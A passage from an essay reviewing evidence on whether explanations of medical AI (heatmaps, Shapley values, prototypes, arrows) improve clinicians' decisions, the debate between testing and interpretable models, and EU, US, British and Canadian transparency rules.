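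Explanations in dermatologists' own terms have done somewhat better. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a system that names the features behind its diagnosis and marks where they are. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, the system increased the trust and confidence of the 116 clinicians who took part, though neither increase shows that they made better diagnoses.

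*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a study in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles while a device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI system. The gain was statistically significant, but over 16 images it amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Their eyes also stopped more often on complex lesions and when they disagreed with the system, which suggests they were working harder on those cases.

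Nicolson and colleagues, at Oxford, tested a prototype network that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. It explains each estimate with heatmaps and similar parts of earlier images. Nine sonographers and one obstetrics trainee estimated ages from 65 images in each of three stages: alone, with the model's estimate, and with both the estimate and its explanation. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6).

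The researchers also measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220 and the sonographer settles on 213, the weight is 13/20 = 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 when participants saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, again not a significant change. Participants would have had an error of only 9.4 days if they had copied the model every time, so their main problem was under-reliance. In the last stage, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance.

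This study might have missed a real benefit. It had only ten participants, and the statistical test for the change in error treated each stage as if different people had taken part, which usually makes a consistent improvement harder to detect. However, everyone saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The task was also unusual, since sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

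The largest gain comes from explanations that a person drew. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the relevant area. A senior radiologist had prepared the advice and drawn the arrows, though some participants believed that an AI had produced the advice. The arrows improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%, which was significant, and the radiologists' by 3.4%, which was not.

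All the advice in that experiment was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice. Their result therefore corresponds to the first row of the 100-case example, where 68 rises to 76. It can't show whether the arrows helped doctors see the disease or just made them more willing to agree. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, doctors often failed to reject incorrect advice.

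| Clinicians | Explanation | Change from the prediction or advice alone | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Heatmaps | Accuracy up 0.8 points | No |
| 76 dermatologists | Named features and regions | Balanced accuracy up 2.8 points | Yes |
| 10 ultrasound clinicians | Prototypes and heatmaps | Error down 1.4 days | No |
| 117 non-radiologists | Arrows, advice always right | Accuracy up 5.7% | Yes |
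| 106 radiologists | Arrows, advice always right | Accuracy up 3.4% | No |

All five changes are improvements, so explanations may well help a little on average. But only the arrows came close to the 5.2 points that the neurosurgeons gained from predictions alone.

### Studies without a bare prediction

Some of the most encouraging results come from studies that compared an explained prediction with no help. *Collaboration between explainable artificial intelligence and pulmonologists improves the accuracy* (Das, Happaerts and Gyselinck, 2023) describes one such study, led from Leuven in Belgium. Sixteen lung specialists at one hospital interpreted the breathing tests of 24 real patients, and then 62 specialists at several hospitals interpreted the tests of 24 different patients. They received suggested diagnoses along with Shapley values, which show how much each measurement contributed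 to the suggestion.

The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose by 10.4 percentage points in the single hospital. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Spirometry in Primary Healthcare* reports that it rose from 69.3% to 74.6% in the larger group. The specialists with the AI also did better than the AI alone, so they weren't simply copying it. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the Shapley values from that of the suggested diagnoses. The paper also lists ArtiQ, a private company in Leuven, among its authors' affiliations, so independent groups should repeat the study.

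*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* has the same limitation. Twenty doctors each judged ten real lung cancer cases, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP values. One task was to predict whether treatment would control the disease. With the model's output, the doctors correctly identified more of the patients whose disease was controlled (sensitivity rose from 0.72 to 0.87) but slightly fewer of the others (specificity fell). Part of the rise in sensitivity may therefore have come from doctors answering "yes" more often, but overall accuracy also improved, from 0.57 to 0.65.

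Both studies used real patients' records, but the doctors' answers did not affect those patients' care. The same is true of the experiments with images. A doctor who knows that nobody will be harmed may accept advice more easily, or check it less carefully, than a doctor on a ward.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* is the study closest to real ward conditions, as it used a physical simulation of an intensive care unit. Doctors changed their dose of fluids or blood-pressure drugs in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion, so unsafe suggestions can do a lot of harm.

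### When the advice is wrong

In a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help clinicians catch a model's errors. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read short case descriptions, with real chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause in each case.

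The Hospitalist reports that every participant first saw two vignettes without a model and then six with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly chose which participants also got heatmaps. Three of the six predictions came from reasonably accurate models and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age.

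Accuracy without a model was 73.0%. Adding the reported changes to that baseline gives:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Deliberately biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of those points, with a 95% interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a recovery of 7.2. So the trial doesn't show that heatmaps make overreliance worse, as explanations do in the 100-case example. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about four points less accurate than they were with no model.

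These heatmaps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with pneumonia, yet many clinicians didn't treat them as a warning. Jabbour suggests that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. A developer who sees a highlighted collarbone may suspect that the model is using a shortcut, while a busy hospital doctor may assume the heatmap is just imprecise. But each participant saw only three biased predictions, and someone who used the same faulty tool for months might notice the pattern.

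Explanations for incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment choices worse in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, according to Nicolson and colleagues. The study used vignettes of patients who needed an antidepressant, and combined correct and incorrect recommendations with several forms of explanation. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had decided which recommendations were correct.

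### Text against heatmaps

The quality of the explanation matters as well as the quality of the advice. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) varied both in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, each with a short patient history and one suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and judged whether the finding was present. The suggestion came alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both, for 20 X-rays each.

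Kayser and colleagues chose the cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of it was factually correct. Factual correctness is different from both faithfulness and the correctness of the advice. For example, a model might wrongly diagnose pneumonia and explain that the lower right lung is cloudy. If the lung is cloudy because part of it has collapsed, the explanation is still factually correct.

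Written explanations alone led to significant overreliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. The program that wrote the text was trained on radiologists' reports, so its explanations probably read like a colleague's. The heatmap may have helped by showing clinicians where to check.

The effect of an explanation depended on whether its correctness matched that of the advice:

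| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Readers accept the advice and do better | Readers doubt the advice and do worse |
| Advice wrong | Readers accept the advice and do worse | Readers notice the error and do better |

Improving explanations therefore won't always improve decisions. If developers made the text more accurate but not the diagnoses, some cases would move from the bottom right of the table to the bottom left, where readers accept a wrong diagnosis because the X-ray is described well. The study can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in a hospital, because the researchers selected cases to cover the whole range of explanation quality.

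### Does expertise protect clinicians?

Experts can compare an explanation with what they would expect to see, so they should be harder to mislead and need explanations less. Some evidence supports this. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes research in which explanations led lay people to defer to the AI too readily, while experienced doctors were more resistant to incorrect advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which the least experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones had no significant gain.

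Gaube and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that the arrows helped non-radiologists more than radiologists, though they are often read that way. The 5.7% gain for non-radiologists was significant and the 3.4% gain for radiologists was not, but the two gains are not far apart, and the reported statistical model didn't test whether they differed. The radiologists also had less room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them considerably too. With arrows and advice they thought came from an AI, the non-radiologists reached 86.8%, close to the 88.0% that radiologists scored with unmarked advice they thought came from a colleague.

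In the lung cancer study, sensitivity rose from 0.68 to 0.83 among specialists and from 0.77 to 0.90 among non-specialists.

Nicolson and colleagues tested whether age, clinical experience, prior opinions of AI or other factors predicted who gained from explanations, and found that none did. Ten participants are too few to rule out such a link, but their responses varied widely. One agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. In the intensive care simulation, doctors whose first doses were far from the group's average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice. A hospital would therefore struggle to identify in advance which staff need protecting.

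### What clinicians say and what they do

Questionnaires cost much less than experiments, and most of their results favour explanations. The imaging review found that trust rose in 24 of 33 assessments. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found only ten that had measured the effect on practising clinicians' trust. Trust increased in five, did not change in three, and rose or fell depending on the form of explanation in two. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones could lower it.

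These ten studies are weak evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all of them. One involved only two doctors, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians had taken part. The count also depends on what qualifies as trust. The review lists Gaube and colleagues' experiment under "no effect", but the non-radiologists in it rated advice with arrows 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale. That rating was based partly on how much they trusted the source.

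Even a well-measured increase in trust is a fairly weak guide to behaviour. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which stated trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance (a correlation of about 0.49). Dermatologists at the extremes of trust showed both over-reliance and under-reliance.

Clinicians' opinions of the explanations may be no better a guide. Nicolson and colleagues report that *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found no correlation between how useful doctors called an explanation and how much it influenced their prescriptions. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes a study in which clinicians treating sepsis rated an AI as more useful when it listed the features behind its advice. Those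 ratings therefore don't show that the lists changed any treatment.

The sonographers seem to be an exception. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve when they got them, and the others tended to get worse (r = −0.74 between rated helpfulness and the change in error). With only ten participants, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.2 and −0.9. The studies also made different comparisons. Nicolson and colleagues compared helpfulness with improvement, while Nagendran and colleagues compared it with influence, and a doctor can be right that an explanation was helpful without knowing how much it changed their decision.

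Other evidence suggests that clinicians don't notice how explanations influence them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists who got explanations based on local features were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those who got prototypes. The radiologists were largely unaware that the type of explanation affected them. Gaube and colleagues had earlier found that clinicians could express scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it.

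Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence in their own estimates without raising their trust in the model. After the sonographers saw explanations, their agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and their agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Neither change was significant. Their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly but significantly, from 3.33 to 3.39. By the end of the study they were also less comfortable using such a model in their own practice (3.5, down from 4.3). Nicolson and colleagues think some participants lost trust because the explanations didn't match the way they judged age themselves. If so, the explanations revealed something true about the model, even though they made people like it less.

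### Can the clinician check the explanation?

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) summarises Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. In this theory, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the easier option.

A doctor can check an arrow that points to a suspected fracture by looking at whether the bone is broken. With a Shapley value of 0.03 for age, the doctor can confirm the patient's age but can't tell whether it should add 0.03 to the risk. A heatmap is only partly checkable, because the doctor can look at the coloured patch, but almost any abnormality there will seem to confirm the diagnosis.

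*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) came close to the ideal. Its network scores every pixel of an X-ray for pneumothorax and diagnoses one if enough pixels score highly. The heatmap shows those scores, so it is part of the model's own calculation. Seven radiology trainees and a medical student saw these heatmaps, along with four earlier cases that the network had got right or wrong. On average, they correctly predicted the network's diagnosis in six of eight cases. When its diagnosis of a case was right, they were also more willing to certify the network for similar cases.

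That behaviour is desirable, but the test was easy in one respect because participants could largely tell the network's answer from the map. There was also no group that saw only the predictions, and trainees who can diagnose a pneumothorax themselves would reject some wrong answers without any explanation.

Checking an explanation isn't enough if the finding doesn't establish the diagnosis. In the cloudy lung example, the doctor sees that the lung is cloudy and accepts the wrong diagnosis. Checking works best when the finding is almost enough to diagnose the disease, as a visible lung edge is for a collapsed lung. When several diseases produce the same finding, the doctor also has to consider what else could have caused it, and none of the usual explanations prompts the doctor to do that.

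Clinicians may not use explanations to check the AI's recommendations at all. Naiseh and colleagues, whose work Rosenbacke and colleagues review, interviewed doctors and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or likely to delay a decision, and others looked through them for support for what they already thought. In a later study of 41 practitioners, explanations made them more inclined to accept recommendations but didn't help them identify the incorrect ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust was well matched to the AI's competence. In three of those 11, some clinicians still followed the AI too readily or sought confirmation of their own views, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

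Designers can make explanations harder to skip, for instance by asking clinicians to confirm a decision before it takes effect or by showing them an alternative diagnosis. Such measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance in a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues but made the system less pleasant to use. On a ward, the extra step would apply to every case, including the large majority that the model gets right.

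Which reasons a system gives may also matter less than expected. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared the Centor score, a standard checklist for sore throats, with three ways of supporting an AI's prediction. For patients without strep throat, participants recommended a confirmatory test in 51% of cases when the system listed each symptom's contribution, 45% when it gave figures for the AI's accuracy, 40% when it showed similar patients, and 30% with the checklist. The three AI versions did not differ significantly, so the study gives no clear evidence that listing reasons changes decisions more than stating how often the model is right.

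## Should clinical trust rest on explanations or on testing?

Ideally, a hospital would know both how a model reaches its answers and how often they are right, but developers can rarely give a reliable explanation of why a large network made a particular diagnosis. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some think good test results are enough. Others want hospitals to use only models whose workings people can understand, at least where mistakes could do serious harm. A third group defends explanations of black-box models, even though those explanations have faults.

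### The case for testing

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods fail in ways that can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They would instead rigorously test a model on patients it has not seen, both from the hospitals that supplied its training data (internal validation) and from elsewhere (external validation). They call this a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

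A heatmap gives a doctor indirect evidence that a diagnosis is right, while testing directly measures how often such diagnoses are right. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that some clinical practices already use heatmaps for quality assurance when software reads chest X-rays. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the comparison of heatmaps with radiologists' outlines, warns in it that heatmaps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

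Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that, because many of the AI devices cleared by American regulators are black boxes, requiring every device to explain itself would in practice require manufacturers to add post hoc explanations. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes their term for what users would gain, "ersatz understanding", meaning that doctors would feel they understood the black box when they had only seen a rationalisation of it.

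Testing can also miss errors, especially in small groups of patients. Suppose a test includes ten patients with a rare condition and the model is right about all of them. Its true error rate for that condition could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that error rate would get all ten right about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, ruling out an error rate above 1% would take about 300 such patients with no mistakes.

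A test can also measure the wrong thing, as tests on inpatient records did in the pneumonia project. A trial that let the model decide which patients to send home might have exposed the asthma rule, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk.

### London's comparison with drugs

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London published the best-known argument for putting testing first. According to *Diffused responsibility*, he thinks that people who demand explainable models wrongly assume that doctors' decisions are more consistent or explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. They use both drugs because there is good evidence that the drugs help.

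London also gives examples of plausible theories that led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, reasoning that the more tissue they removed, the less likely the cancer was to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. He concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients enough to make up for less accurate diagnoses.

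The asthma rule doesn't change London's mind, because nobody had tested the pneumonia model for deciding who needed hospital care. He would approve models only for tasks on which they have passed tests, much as regulators approve drugs for specific conditions.

This is a good policy, but someone has to notice that the task has changed. According to Caruana, the pneumonia team noticed because of a readable rule.

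### Where models differ from drugs

Unlike an aspirin tablet, which is much the same in every hospital, a model depends on the equipment that supplies its data. De Fauw and colleagues' retinal system, for example, made far more referral errors on scans from another manufacturer's device. A test result therefore applies to a model used with particular equipment and patients.

A change in the patient population can matter even if the model works equally well on everyone. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in two places.

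| | Patients with the disease | Detected | False alarms | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist hospital | 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| General clinic | 30 | 27 | 97 | 22% |

A clinic doctor who trusted the model as much as the hospital's doctors do would be wrong about most of the patients it flagged.

A model's failures are also harder to spot than a drug's. A drug's side effects often cause symptoms that a patient can report, but a patient whose lung nodule the model has missed may feel well for months. To monitor a model, a hospital needs to know the true diagnoses, which may arrive late or never. If the model flags a patient as likely to deteriorate and prompt treatment prevents this, the warning can look like a false alarm in the record.

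These differences are reasons to test models more thoroughly and to keep testing them. London also recommends this, through tests on several datasets, trials that compare the model with standard care, and audits after it enters use. Most of the differences don't favour explanations, since the clinic's doctors couldn't learn from a heatmap or a list of Shapley values that only 22% of positive results are right. But a hospital can't use the comparison with drugs to justify buying a model that developers have tested only on stored records. The retinal system did well on stored scans but much worse in the later trial with optometry patients.

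### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than trust black boxes or try to explain them. An explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, she reasons, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

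This applies to explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. In the fever-and-cough example, the statement "Without the fever, the model would have predicted 0.10 instead of 0.60" is exactly true for the patient with both symptoms, though nobody could rebuild the model from it.

Rudin's practical objections are harder to answer. Doctors often have information that a model lacks, such as that a patient lives alone and can't climb stairs. With a readable score, they can see whether the model already includes that information and adjust if it doesn't. Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 inputs. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will have at least one error. A three-rule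 model that used only age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

That result illustrates her main claim, which is that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. She explains why with what researchers call the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

R = {models f for which error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}

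Here ε is the loss of accuracy someone is willing to accept. Real data are limited, so many different models can fit them about equally well. Rudin argues that if the set of these models is large and varied, it probably contains one that people can understand.

For data in tables, there is fairly good evidence that interpretable models can perform as well as black boxes. The readable pneumonia model did slightly better than random forests. In a 2018 contest on credit scoring, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but an interpretable model did just as well. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the team gained more by reading the models and correcting problems they found in the data.

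But an equally accurate readable model may not exist, and finding one can require a lot of computing and expert work. On the second pneumonia dataset, the network was much more accurate than logistic regression. Someone might have closed that gap by building a more flexible readable model.

Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) would require the deployer to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that this would keep almost all black boxes out of high-stakes use. Such a proof would be close to impossible, since there is always another model to try. Rudin's weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces a black box must also report how accurate interpretable methods are, seems much more workable. It would let a hospital see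 how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

### Does the claim hold for images?

Images are a harder case because a readable formula needs inputs that mean something to people, and individual pixels don't. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains here and that interpretability is much harder to define. Her answer is the prototype network, which she reports is about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. She has worked on these networks herself, and her example is recognising birds, so her result is weak evidence about medical scans.

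Two other readable designs for medical images, De Fauw and colleagues' two-step system and Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models for knee X-rays, were about as accurate as ordinary networks. Such designs may lose more accuracy where doctors can't name everything that matters for the answer.

Even the successful designs are readable only in part, because a network that nobody can read still has to turn pixels into a tissue map, a spiculation score or a similarity to a prototype. As Rudin's supporters can point out, this is much better than nothing, since a radiologist can compare a tissue map with the scan. But the radiologist is then checking the network's findings, not reading its computation, and Rudin's argument about tables of data doesn't apply to these designs.

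### The defence of explanations

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate a black box, but argues that they can still improve doctors' working understanding of a model, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The experiments with clinicians only weakly support the claim about accuracy.

Finding errors is a better reason to keep explanations. Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of equipment. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this, a considerable concession to those who defend explanations. Developers can test such a clue by editing the image. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept this use, since they object to relying on explanations for decisions about individual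 patients.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, turn London's phrase against him. They argue that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice, because human factors can stop extra accuracy from reaching patients. For example, suppose doctors are right 70% of the time by themselves. They follow a black box that is 90% accurate in half of cases, and a readable model that is 86% accurate in nine cases out of ten. If their choice of when to follow has nothing to do with whether the model is right, the results are:

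black box: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80

readable model: 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.84

A less accurate but more readable model could lead to better decisions if doctors followed it more often, but someone would have to show that they do. A trial that measured patients' outcomes under both this model and the more accurate one would settle the matter without any theory about trust. Hatherley and colleagues' argument is therefore also a reason to test models together with the people who use them.

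Other reasons for explanations concern patients' rights more than accuracy. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* lists autonomy, informed consent and responsibility among them. Consent doesn't clearly require an explanation of the model's output. Patients can agree to take lithium without knowing how it works, as long as they know its risks and the alternatives. Similarly, patients might want to know that a model influenced their diagnosis and how often it is wrong for people like them.

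To contest a decision, a patient who has been refused admission may need to know which facts the model used, because one of them could be false. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. In 2020, they listed what a patient needs to contest an AI diagnosis: information about the system's use of data, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work is divided between the system and the staff. Most of this describes the system in general, so the hospital could supply it without explaining the model's internal workings.

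Defenders also say that doctors can't take responsibility for advice whose reasons they don't know. But doctors already take responsibility for acting on laboratory tests they couldn't explain in detail. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which collects arguments from both sides, quotes the view that clinicians don't need a detailed explanation of each output if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. An unfaithful explanation could make matters worse, because a doctor who copied it into the patient's notes would be recording a false reason for the decision.

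Test results from similar patients are therefore a better reason to trust a decision about one patient than any current explanation of a black box. A readable model that is equally accurate is better still, because people can search it for problems like the asthma rule. *The Allure of Simplicity* goes further and prefers interpretable design to both explanation and reliance on proven accuracy. That is reasonable for tables of clinical data, but no fully readable model exists yet for most medical images.

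### What European law requires

Laws mostly require information about a device, which covers what it is for, whom its developers tested it on and how often it is wrong. This information is the same for every patient, whereas an explanation of an output concerns one patient. People often describe both as transparency.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats medical AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the hospitals that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover subjects such as purpose, accuracy and known risks, but have to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable". Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, guard against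 overreliance, interpret its output correctly and override it. Neither article prescribes an explanation method or an interpretable model.

Article 86 gives individuals a narrow right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rest on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare. Medical devices are covered by Annex I instead, so a patient can't use Article 86 to ask why an X-ray network found a tumour unless the system also has an Annex III use. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but not necessarily the network's internal reasons. Rudin complained in 2018 that earlier EU data protection rules didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. Article 86's wording, "clear and meaningful", doesn't settle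 this either.

The EU's requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, including medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It didn't postpone Article 86, but the right in that article depends on classification rules that start only in December 2027, so its effect before then is uncertain.

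Hospitals may also keep using older software that never has to meet Articles 13 and 14. A system already on the market before its compliance deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new copies of it. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where existing product laws protect people well enough that some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited.

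Medical devices could become exempt from most of the Act. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a December 2025 proposal to move them from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. The July regulation moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

### What American, British and Canadian regulators ask for

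In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic, meaning how the device reached a result. They therefore always expect information about the device, but expect an explanation of its outputs only when one is available. Health Canada's 2025 guidance for manufacturers likewise treats transparency as the clear communication of information that could affect risks and patient outcomes.

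Under American law, explanations can help software avoid regulation as a medical device. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA's current guidance on it is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026). To qualify, software must support health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA regulates decision-support software that doesn't meet the conditions as a medical device (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

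Most of the information the FDA recommends providing for independent review describes the software in general. The law firm Frier Levitt lists the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that outputs should include patient-specific context, which comes closer to explaining a single recommendation.

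A doctor also needs time to review that basis. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now says that software for time-critical decisions may fail this condition, though it hasn't defined "time-critical". A program that warns of a sudden collapse might therefore need to be regulated as a device, even if it lists its reasons clearly.

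The exemption also does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a developer who adds heatmaps to a chest X-ray network still has to meet the FDA's requirements for a medical device.
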